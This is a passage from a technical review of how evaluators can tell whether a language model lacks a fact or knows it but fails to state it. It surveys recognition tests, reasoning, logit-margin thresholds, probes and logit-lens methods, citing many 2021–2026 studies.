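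In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) give a reason to doubt that such a link always exists. They studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse and found little sign that the resulting models store a fact in a single form usable in both directions. The internal evidence was consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction. A model that passes the direct question and fails the reverse one has the fact, so its error is an execution failure. But the fix may be the same as for a knowledge failure, which is more training text, this time with the club first.

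### Recognising the answer and completing it

Options make a question easier in other ways too. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce answers much faster than the ability to recognize true statements. A recognition test can therefore detect a fact that a model has only partly learned or has begun to lose.

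A multiple-choice question can also mislead evaluators about what the model would say. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training text with new ones, the models produced the new answers but accepted both old and new as correct. An evaluator who offered only the old answer and a random wrong one would conclude that the model still held the old fact. The options should include the model's own wrong answer and any outdated one.

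The multiple-choice questions should also test the same facts as the open questions. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that specialist training cut a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, from 65.03 to 43.95, while scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. This would be expected if the model had lost recall but kept the knowledge. But the benchmarks ask about different things, so this comparison alone cannot show that the model would still recognise the TriviaQA answers it no longer gave.

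Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models a much smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer, and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token made every model worse, so the benefit did not come merely from being given a first token.

The correct token still gives some information about the answer, as Sok and colleagues acknowledge. It can be a whole word in English, and it helped less in Russian, where it is often a single letter. To distinguish recognizing the answer from guessing it from the hint, they also gave models false starts of the same answer type that were equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct starts more confidently. Reasoning without a hint also corrected most of the errors that the hint corrected.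 These results suggest that many of the corrected errors were execution failures, but a single corrected answer could still be a good guess from its first few letters.

### When a known answer disappears

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, started with questions that a model could answer and looked for prompts that made it fail. Three small open models answered each trivia question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. If all six answers were right, the researchers counted the fact as known. If none were right, they labelled the error as ignorance, or HK−. They left out questions with one to five right answers.

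They then put the known questions into new prompts. One asked for factual and precise answers, one asked in the voice of an invented persona, one described a weak student who only needed to pass a test, and one began with three wrong answers to other questions. The models now got 4–24% of the known questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues call these mistakes HK+ errors. Even the request for factual answers caused some. Under that prompt, Gemma 2 9B called a solid with five flat faces a "pentagon", though it had earlier answered "pentahedron".

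Some of these errors may come from the set-up. The mild prompts contained one worked example instead of three, so they differed in more than wording. Responses were scored as correct only if the exact answer appeared within five tokens, so a model that began with a few polite words could be marked wrong without making a mistake.

Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9–51% of the HK+ errors, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, but only 1–3% of the HK− errors. This is evidence that a better prompt helps with HK+ errors but does little for HK− errors. It is weaker evidence that the two groups differ in what the model has stored, because the researchers had already sorted the questions by whether a neutral prompt produced the answer.

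An "ignorance" label here is also weaker evidence that the model lacks a fact than an encoding failure is in WikiProfile. Six independent failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 39%. Calderon and colleagues' encoding tasks, which restore the original paragraph, would probably detect some of the facts labeled as ignorance. Six correct answers out of six in one format is a narrower test of knowledge than WikiProfile's, which requires passing in both directions and in two wordings. Many of Simhi and colleagues' known facts could therefore count as unknown in WikiProfile.

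A correct answer may therefore be fragile, and Shi, Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in models' hidden states in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (October 2026). The study covers 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, 76,766 queries and 16 open models. They varied each item's wording, format, surrounding context and language, and recorded the hidden state just before the model began its answer. After removing shifts common to all items, they measured how far each item's state had drifted. The stability score is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the drift divided by the typical distance between two items of the same kind.

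Shi and colleagues found that, among items a model first answered correctly, it was more likely to answer the stable ones correctly after rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on new versions of the question was 83.8% for stable items and 66.3% for unstable ones. The result isn't circular, because they calculated stability from kinds of variation other than the one they scored. Stability did not rise steadily with model size. Between the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1%, while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

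The drift score adds little to what an evaluator could learn more easily. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to predict changed answers from the model, the type of fact and the type of variation. Adding the drift score raised its AUC by only 0.012. For most purposes, asking the question in several formats and languages is a more direct test of whether an answer will stay the same.

### Recalled or worked out?

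When a model gives an answer only after reasoning, it may have recalled the answer or inferred it from other facts. For example, a model that knows Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted new bands could infer that the band probably played its first gig there, without having stored that fact.

Reasoning could also help by making answers more varied, which raises the chance that at least one is right. Calderon and colleagues rule this out as the main explanation for models trained to think, because thinking made those models correct more consistently across the eight answers. The Gemma 3 models reasoned only because they were prompted to, and reasoning made them more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to get nearly all of them right.

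The remaining explanations are recall and inference. Calderon and colleagues favour recall because thinking helped far more with encoded facts and the questions did not require several steps. They concede that inference would produce some of the same pattern, since a model that lacks one fact about a band may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested the explanations by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra computation mattered. The filler states no facts, so the model cannot have worked out these answers in writing,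 though it could still have combined facts internally.

Filler never fully matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. They describe this as priming, in which related facts make the right one easier to recall.

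One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate priming from inference. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also succeeded when given the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. That may be priming, but the list also changes the question to "who came after the ninth king?", which a model could answer without having stored the fact that Birendra was the tenth. It is harder to see how a model could infer the year in which the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini answered 2019 without reasoning and, correctly, 2018 with either real reasoning or long filler. The correct answer could be luck, since this is a single question and the two years are adjacent, but questions of this kind are better for testing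 recall.

Whether the model recalled the fact or inferred it, it had what it needed, so its earlier error was an execution failure if the evaluator's standard allows for reasoning. The difference matters for predicting other answers, because a stored fact should be available in other contexts, while an inferred one depends on the model having the right premises and enough time to reason in each case.

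The facts a model states while reasoning can also be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, Gemini answered correctly after 41.4% of reasoning traces whose facts were all true, and after 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. Reasoning can also lead a model to drop a correct answer it had already reached.

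An evaluator should let the model reason and sample several answers before recording a knowledge failure. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question and found that reasoning often helped more as the number of attempts grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer. The prompt also matters. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that by default the models do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts. Some answers that can be read from a model's hidden states still never appear in 1,000 samples.

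## Checking the probabilities of the possible answers

Sampling shows an evaluator only the answers a model gives. The model also assigns a probability to every other possible answer, and these probabilities can show that it ranks right answers above wrong ones but still gives wrong answers.

Yes-or-no questions are the simplest case. Suppose a model must say whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Its logit margin is

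$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

If the evaluator allows only these two words and sets the temperature to 0, the model answers YES whenever $m$ is above 0. Zero is then the *decision threshold*, but it may not separate the margins of the true conclusions from those of the false ones. Here is a made-up example with eight conclusions.

| Conclusions | Margins | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four true | 3.4, 3.1, 2.9, 2.5 | all YES |
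| Four false | 2.7, 2.2, 1.9, 1.6 | all YES |

Every margin is positive, so the model outputs YES all eight times and scores 50%, which is chance level. But when each true conclusion is paired with each false one, the true conclusion has the higher margin in 15 of the 16 pairs, an AUC of 0.94. Raising the threshold to 2.4 would make seven of the eight answers correct.

Asking each question many times and taking the majority answer would not correct these errors. At temperature 1, the model would say YES about 97% of the time to the highest-scoring true conclusion and 83% of the time to the lowest-scoring false one, so the majority would be YES every time. The evaluator would have to compare how often each question got a YES, which is slower but may be the only method available for some commercial models. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum,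 quotes an error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". On Google's forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the newer models did not return them either. Most of the evidence on checking probabilities therefore comes from open models.

Psychologists separate ranking from threshold in signal detection theory. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the true and false cases on a scale of evidence, in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, where $H$ is the rate of YES answers to true cases, $F$ is the rate of YES answers to false ones, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function:

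$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z(H) + z(F))$$

If a model always outputs YES, $H$ and $F$ are both 1 and $z(1)$ is infinite, so the evaluator can't estimate sensitivity from the answers alone and needs the margins.

Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also mix sensitivity with the criterion. In practice, the two can be separated only approximately. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes attempts to push models towards one answer. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move in either direction, and sensitivity also shifted reliably in three of them.

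### A model that always says YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a real model that behaves like the made-up one. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for one word, YES or NO. Their 600 arguments used 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Every argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, usually adding or removing a negation.

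The model answered YES all 1,200 times. It also answered YES to 503 more false conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules, and it kept answering YES when they swapped the order of the options.

Its margins nevertheless ranked true conclusions above false ones with an AUC of 0.887. A probe trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data. Every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. This distance is the *threshold offset*, which is about 4.4 in the made-up example.

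Villuri and colleagues then fitted a new threshold on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labelled answers, but only because the researchers knew that half the conclusions were true. A probe has a separate weight for every number in the hidden state, so it can learn much more from its labels than a single threshold can. The improvement from changing the threshold is therefore better evidence that the ranking came from the model itself.

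Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4%. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem mostly to have moved the margins back around the threshold instead of teaching the model logic. They also reordered some trials, since the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

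It is less clear how much of the ranking reflects logic, because some false conclusions are implausible whatever the premises. A probe still scored 0.817 when the model read only the conclusion, compared with 0.962 when it also read the premises. When the false conclusion used the same words as the true one in swapped roles, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model does use the premises. Villuri and colleagues ran this control on the probe, but plausibility could account for a similar amount of the margin's 0.887.

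They also varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because accuracy is 50% whenever all the margins fall on one side of the threshold. But for a given model, the AUC of the margins varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. If two wordings of a test give very different scores, the evaluator should suspect the threshold before concluding that one wording requires more skill.

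The 0.6B model had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before any training on human preferences, so that training did not cause this offset. It was a plausible cause because it can make models too agreeable.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with a probe's output to find where the model lost the correct verdict.

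| Case | Margin | Probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | A change that uses the model's internal states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | Neither of these |

One model can show more than one of these problems. Qwen3-0.6B's errors on the logic task were mostly miscalibration, because the margin contained most of the information the probe could detect. The rest was concealed, and it accounted for the probe's AUC being 0.076 higher than the margin's. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the difference was only 0.008.

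To check that their method could return a null result, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. The 0.6B model again said YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so both measures found almost no sign of the answer. On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer.

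The model's errors on the long paths count as a knowledge failure under these tests. But the model had to answer at once, and "absent" means only that a simple probe found no verdict when it answered. A model that wrote down the ant's position after each move might well succeed.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their results on a logic task support this, but results on other tasks do not. On factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that hidden states revealed more than output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) also found information that the models' predictions did not reflect, and improved accuracy by adjusting the hidden states.

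The clearest counterexample is *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026), which tested whether five models could tell if a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral in two collections of recordings. On average, the models answered correctly 47.4% of the time. The best simple rule fitted to the logits of the four options would have scored about 57%, and a probe on the full hidden state scored 75.2%. About 10 points of the gap therefore came from a poor decision rule, and 18 from information that those logits did not contain.

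Phi-4-MM came close to pure concealment on one collection. It scored 27.9%, when guessing would give 25%. The best rule applied to its logits reached only 35.4%, while the probe reached 72.2%. However, when Peng and Nuchged replaced some of the extra information available to the probe with that from a recording of another emotion, the models' answers rarely changed, so the models may not normally use it.

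### Failures that a new threshold cannot repair

The 8B model in Villuri and colleagues' study had a different problem. It usually reached the right verdict but did not always give it in the required form. When it answered freely, it scored 84.8%, below the 4B version's 93.2%, and 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers compared only the logits of those two words, it scored 94.3% at the ordinary threshold of zero. Fitting a new threshold made no real difference (94.2%).

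Arbitrary labels could reverse the model's ranking of conclusions. The researchers asked for "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they did not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. Reversing the ranking would give 0.97, so the model separated supported conclusions from unsupported ones almost perfectly but associated them with the wrong letters. Moving the threshold leaves accuracy near 50%, so an evaluator who tried only that fix could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

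A threshold fitted to one wording also works less well with another. For the 0.6B model, accuracy was 77–83% when the two wordings had similar offsets and 63–75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

Probes did recover some correct verdicts that the margin missed. The 4B model made 82 errors, and a probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of them, or about 52. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, only 1.8 points above the model's, so it also got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. Counting only the errors that a probe corrects would exaggerate its advantage.

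All these results come from artificial tasks in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The large offset also disappeared by 4 billion parameters under the main wording, so the always-YES model is weak evidence of how often larger models fail this way.

### Label bias in older and newer models

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had described misplaced thresholds several years earlier, in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They had GPT-3 label film reviews as positive or negative after a few worked examples. Reordering the same four examples could raise the accuracy of a small version of the model from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 was more likely to choose labels that were frequent in the prompt, came near its end, or were common words in the training text. With one prompt, requiring a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5 before calling a review positive gave 94% accuracy. On the logit margin, this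 moves the threshold from 0 to about 0.75.

Zhao and colleagues estimated GPT-3's bias toward particular labels without labelled data, by replacing the review it was asked to classify with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability by its probability for empty inputs like this one, which raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. When Villuri and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy reached only 55.9%. Different placeholders gave bias estimates up to two standard deviations apart, so they could not use empty inputs to measure the model's bias on real arguments.

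Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, used real questions instead. They took 100 questions in which each option was correct equally often, averaged the log probability of each option, and subtracted that average from the option's log probability on all the other questions. The accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.0% to 87.9% on simple reading questions, but changed by less than a percentage point on four-option exam questions. The small change suggests that a fixed preference for certain letters did not cause the errors on the exam questions.

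Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the larger and instruction-tuned ones were usually less biased. Only about 10% of the corrections kept most of their benefit with another model or prompt format, and 22% did with another dataset.

Yes-or-no bias also appears in 2026 models when they answer without written reasoning. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was Yes and questions whose correct answer was No, and used the lower of the two as its score. Only nine models scored above 50%, the score expected from guessing. Qwen3-0.6B again said Yes to nearly everything.

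This measure is harder to interpret for strong models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57%, but on plainly worded questions it accepted 89% of the valid inferences and rejected 87% of the invalid ones, which shows little bias. Its score fell because of negated questions about invalid inferences, for which the answer key is open to dispute. In one such item, the premise is that Savir *might* be at the party, and the question is whether it is false that he will *probably* be there. The keyed answer is Yes, but the premise leaves open whether he will probably be there, so No is a reasonable answer. On the plainly worded questions alone, ten of the 29 models scored above 50% on both valid and invalid inferences.

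### Clues in the text of a written answer

A longer answer can show visible signs of being wrong, which a one-word answer rarely does. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and used two stronger language models to grade them. The researchers then tried to predict the grades from ten visible features of each answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model under strict grading, these features reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, so the errors were visible in the text itself.

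Poor grading can make a probe look better than it is. Villuri and colleagues first graded answers by keywords. Keyword matches depend partly on surface features of the text, which a probe can also learn. When they replaced the keywords with the language-model judges, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and different predictors performed best.

Hidden states may still contain information beyond the visible text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines 412 responses that a filter selected for not stating an answer in their first 48 tokens. Hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for visible features. However, only 45 of those answers were wrong, and the filter missed 15 responses that did state an answer early.

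The output probabilities can be as informative as a probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares ways of predicting which physics questions expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. A probe had an AUC only 0.033 higher than a score based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. With 135 groups of questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who reports a successful probe should therefore also report how well predictions based on the visible text and on the output probabilities did on the same questions.

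### A correct answer among the top candidates

For open questions, which have no fixed pair of answers to compare, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed Hits@k in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* It is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the $k$ most likely next tokens. They tested Llama 3 8B on facts about the most common entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The model answered 9.8% of the questions correctly, but its Hits@k scores were much higher.

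| Candidates examined ($k$) | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits@k (%) | 48.3 | 61.3 | 83.4 | 90.5 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that models store far more knowledge than they express, but their matching rule weakens the evidence for this. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "West" would be a hit for "Manchester" because both contain "est". With a hundred tokens to check, many matches could be accidental. Counting how often wrong answers of the same type get a hit would be a useful control.

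A second experiment gives a better estimate of how many correct answers the models could have given. The prompt had told models to say "unsure" if they did not know the answer. When a model did so, Tao and colleagues removed that response and similar uninformative tokens, took the most likely remaining candidate, and let the model continue. Accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for the 70B version, so some "unsure" responses had hidden a correct answer. But "unsure" already counted as wrong, so replacing it with a guess could hardly lower accuracy, and the 8B model's gain is tiny compared with its Hits@100 of 90.5%.

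Even an exact match near the top may be a guess based on the type of question. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) compares older models' predictions of facts such as a person's birthplace with their predictions when the subject's name is missing. The two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.6 for more than half of the types of fact. A model that ranks London highly as a birthplace for anyone will get some Londoners right without having learned anything about them.

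A partial remedy comes from Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, who were working on a different problem. Several wordings of a correct answer have to share its probability. Asked what a person could use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub" and little to "Whirlpool bath", even if only the second is on the list of options. Holtzman and colleagues therefore scored each answer $y$ by how much the question $x$ raised its probability:

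$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". Scoring answers this way raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easier ARC science questions it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%, so it can't safely replace ordinary scoring. But the same comparison can test a top-$k$ hit. If "Oasis" is no more likely after a question about the Boardwalk club than after one about an unnamed club, its high rank is no evidence that the model connects "Oasis" with the Boardwalk club.

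Under Gekhman and colleagues' stricter test, a model fully knows a fact only if every correct answer scores higher than every plausible wrong one. Gemma's generation probabilities for the maker of the Volvo B58 bus fail this test, but Gemma would count as knowing the maker if the correct answer only had to be among its top two candidates.

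## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens and early exit

The probabilities discussed so far come from a model's last layer. An evaluator who has the weights can also apply the model's output step to an earlier layer, which shows the token the model would predict if the computation ended there. If the right answer ranks first at a middle layer but not at the last, the error looks like an execution failure, and the evaluator learns roughly where in the model it arose.

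This technique is the *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ of the prompt's last token after layer $\ell$ and computes

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

LayerNorm rescales the numbers in the hidden state to a standard range. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row of weights for each vocabulary token, and multiplying a row by the rescaled hidden state gives that token's logit.

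Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens in effect sets to zero the updates that later layers would add to the hidden state. Applying the lens at layer 16 is therefore the same as removing every layer after it, and taking the model's answer there is a form of *early exit*.

Here is a made-up model with three layers, a hidden state of two numbers, and no LayerNorm. The row of $W_U$ for "Volvo" is (2, 1) and the row for "BMW" is (1, 3).

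| After layer | Update | Hidden state | Logit of "Volvo" | Logit of "BMW" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (4, 0) | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | (3, 3) | 9 | 12 |

If these were the only two tokens, "Volvo" would have a probability of 98% after layer 2, but the model would answer "BMW" with a probability of 95%. The last layer raised the logit of "Volvo" from 8 to 9, but it raised the logit of "BMW" by more.

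### The tuned lens and SimLens

The logit lens relies on middle layers representing information in the same format as the last layer, which they often don't. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that each token received from the lens and from the final layer of the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B. At most layers, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times larger than the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. With a bias of 4 to 5 bits, "Volvo" could be the lens's top token at some layer whatever the question was. In two other models, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

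Their *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the hidden state into the last layer's format, and $b_\ell$ stands in for the average effect of the missing updates. Belrose and colleagues trained both to reproduce the model's own final output on ordinary text. Unlike a probe, the tuned lens is not trained on correct answers, so it can't learn the task from them. They also erased the features that most affected the lens and found that these tended to affect the model most too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at one layer of Pythia 410M. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds the plain lens hard to trust at early layers. It also checks whether the tuned lens's early readings merely reflect its training, and concludes that they don't.

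But a lens trained to predict the final output may miss the steps that lead to it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report evidence that the tuned lens skips more intermediate computation than the plain logit lens does. They also describe a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's present and later outputs. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

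*SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the translation with more of the model's own computation. From a chosen layer onwards, it keeps only the marker that opens the input and the last token of the prompt, and runs these two through the remaining layers. On the ARC science questions, using older models with 7 billion parameters, SimLens matched the full model's accuracy by layer 18, while the plain lens only began to improve at layer 21. On newer models, SimLens scored between 1.1 points lower and 0.7 points higher than the plain lens when each method used its best layer. Its main advantage on these models is recovering the answer earlier.

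An earlier reading from SimLens doesn't mean that the model had reached the answer by that layer, because the remaining layers may have completed the computation. Those layers couldn't attend to the rest of the prompt, though, so any information they needed from the question must already have been in those two hidden states.

### Overthinking in image classifiers

The idea that extra layers can spoil a correct answer comes from research on images. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six small classifiers to existing image networks, at points from 15% to 90% of the way through the computation. They froze the original network and trained only the classifiers, which were in effect probes. They say a network *overthinks* an image if any of the six early predictions is correct. Overthinking is wasteful if the final prediction is also correct, and destructive if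 it is wrong.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, 95% of images did not need the network's full depth. The figure was 81% with 100 categories and 69% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. A perfect rule for when to stop would have cut computation by 73%, 55% and 40% respectively.

The destructive cases made up as much as half of a network's errors. The VGG-16 network classified 59% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly, and at least one early classifier was right on another 16%. Stopping at a correct classifier whenever there was one would therefore have given an accuracy of 75%.

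That figure overstates what the network could do, because it gives credit if any of seven predictions is right. A network that predicts "banana" at some layers and "ice cream" at others gets credit whichever one the picture shows. When Kaya and colleagues instead stopped the network once a prediction was confident enough, a rule that doesn't require knowing the answer, VGG-16's accuracy rose from 58.6% to at most 60.4%. The rule usually missed the correct predictions that later layers overturned, because their average confidence was only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

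A deliberately sabotaged network gives clearer evidence that late layers can override a correct answer. It classified almost any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On those pictures, the fourth early classifier was right 87% of the time and the final layer 12%. Stopping at a confident early prediction restored accuracy to 84%.

### False examples and critical layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the same effect in language models. They gave 11 open models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and then a new case. The example labels were all correct in one version and consistently wrong in the other, with positive sentences labelled "negative" and negative sentences labelled "positive". They repeated this on 14 datasets. They considered only the probabilities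 of the permitted labels, and corrected for label bias by comparing each label's probability with its median over the dataset.

With 40 examples, false labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, by 28 points. On tasks with more than two classes, the share of answers that matched the false pattern doubled as the number of examples rose, so the errors were not simply random.

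Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were true or false. At a certain depth, which they call the *critical layer*, the two accuracies diverged, and accuracy with false examples began to fall. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Stopping after layer 16 was more accurate than running the whole model on all but one dataset.

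They also removed different parts of the later layers, with these average results (accuracy in %):

| Model | Labels in the examples | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late attention removed | Only late feed-forward parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | false | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | false | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
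| GPT2-XL | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | false | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

GPT-J gained 10.3 points with false labels and lost 1.5 with correct ones. Its accuracy after layer 16 was still 16 points lower with false labels than with correct ones, so the false labels had already reduced accuracy considerably by then. GPT-NeoX gained only 0.9 points with false labels, less than the standard error of about 1.5, and it gained half as much with correct labels.

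Small gains are especially suspect if someone picked the layer after seeing the results. Suppose ten layers were equally accurate, and each measurement had an independent error of 1.5 points. The best of the ten would look about 2.3 points better than it was. Neighbouring layers share most of their computation, so the true exaggeration would be smaller, but it could still account for much of GPT2-XL's gain of 2.7 points, though not for GPT-J's gain. Halawi and colleagues also used one cut-off per model for this comparison, so luck could inflate their result less than if they had chosen a layer for each dataset. Luck could inflate Kaya and colleagues' ideal figure far more, because it in effect chooses a layer for each image.

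### What removing attention heads adds

Removing all the late layers gives the same result as the lens, so that column of the table is not independent evidence. Removing only their attention or only their feed-forward parts is a new experiment. In GPT-J, removing the late attention recovered almost as much accuracy as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the late feed-forward parts recovered hardly any. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so this fits the idea that the model was copying labels from the examples.

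Each attention part consists of several *heads*, which look at the earlier text in different ways. Halawi and colleagues searched for heads that look back at the labels of similar examples. In their toy dataset, where the prompt might label "tomato" and "kale" as "sport", such a head would attend to "sport" when the new item was "beet". They scored each head by

$$PM = \sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \; - \; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i$$

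where $a_i$ is the attention the head pays to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of possible labels. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layer.

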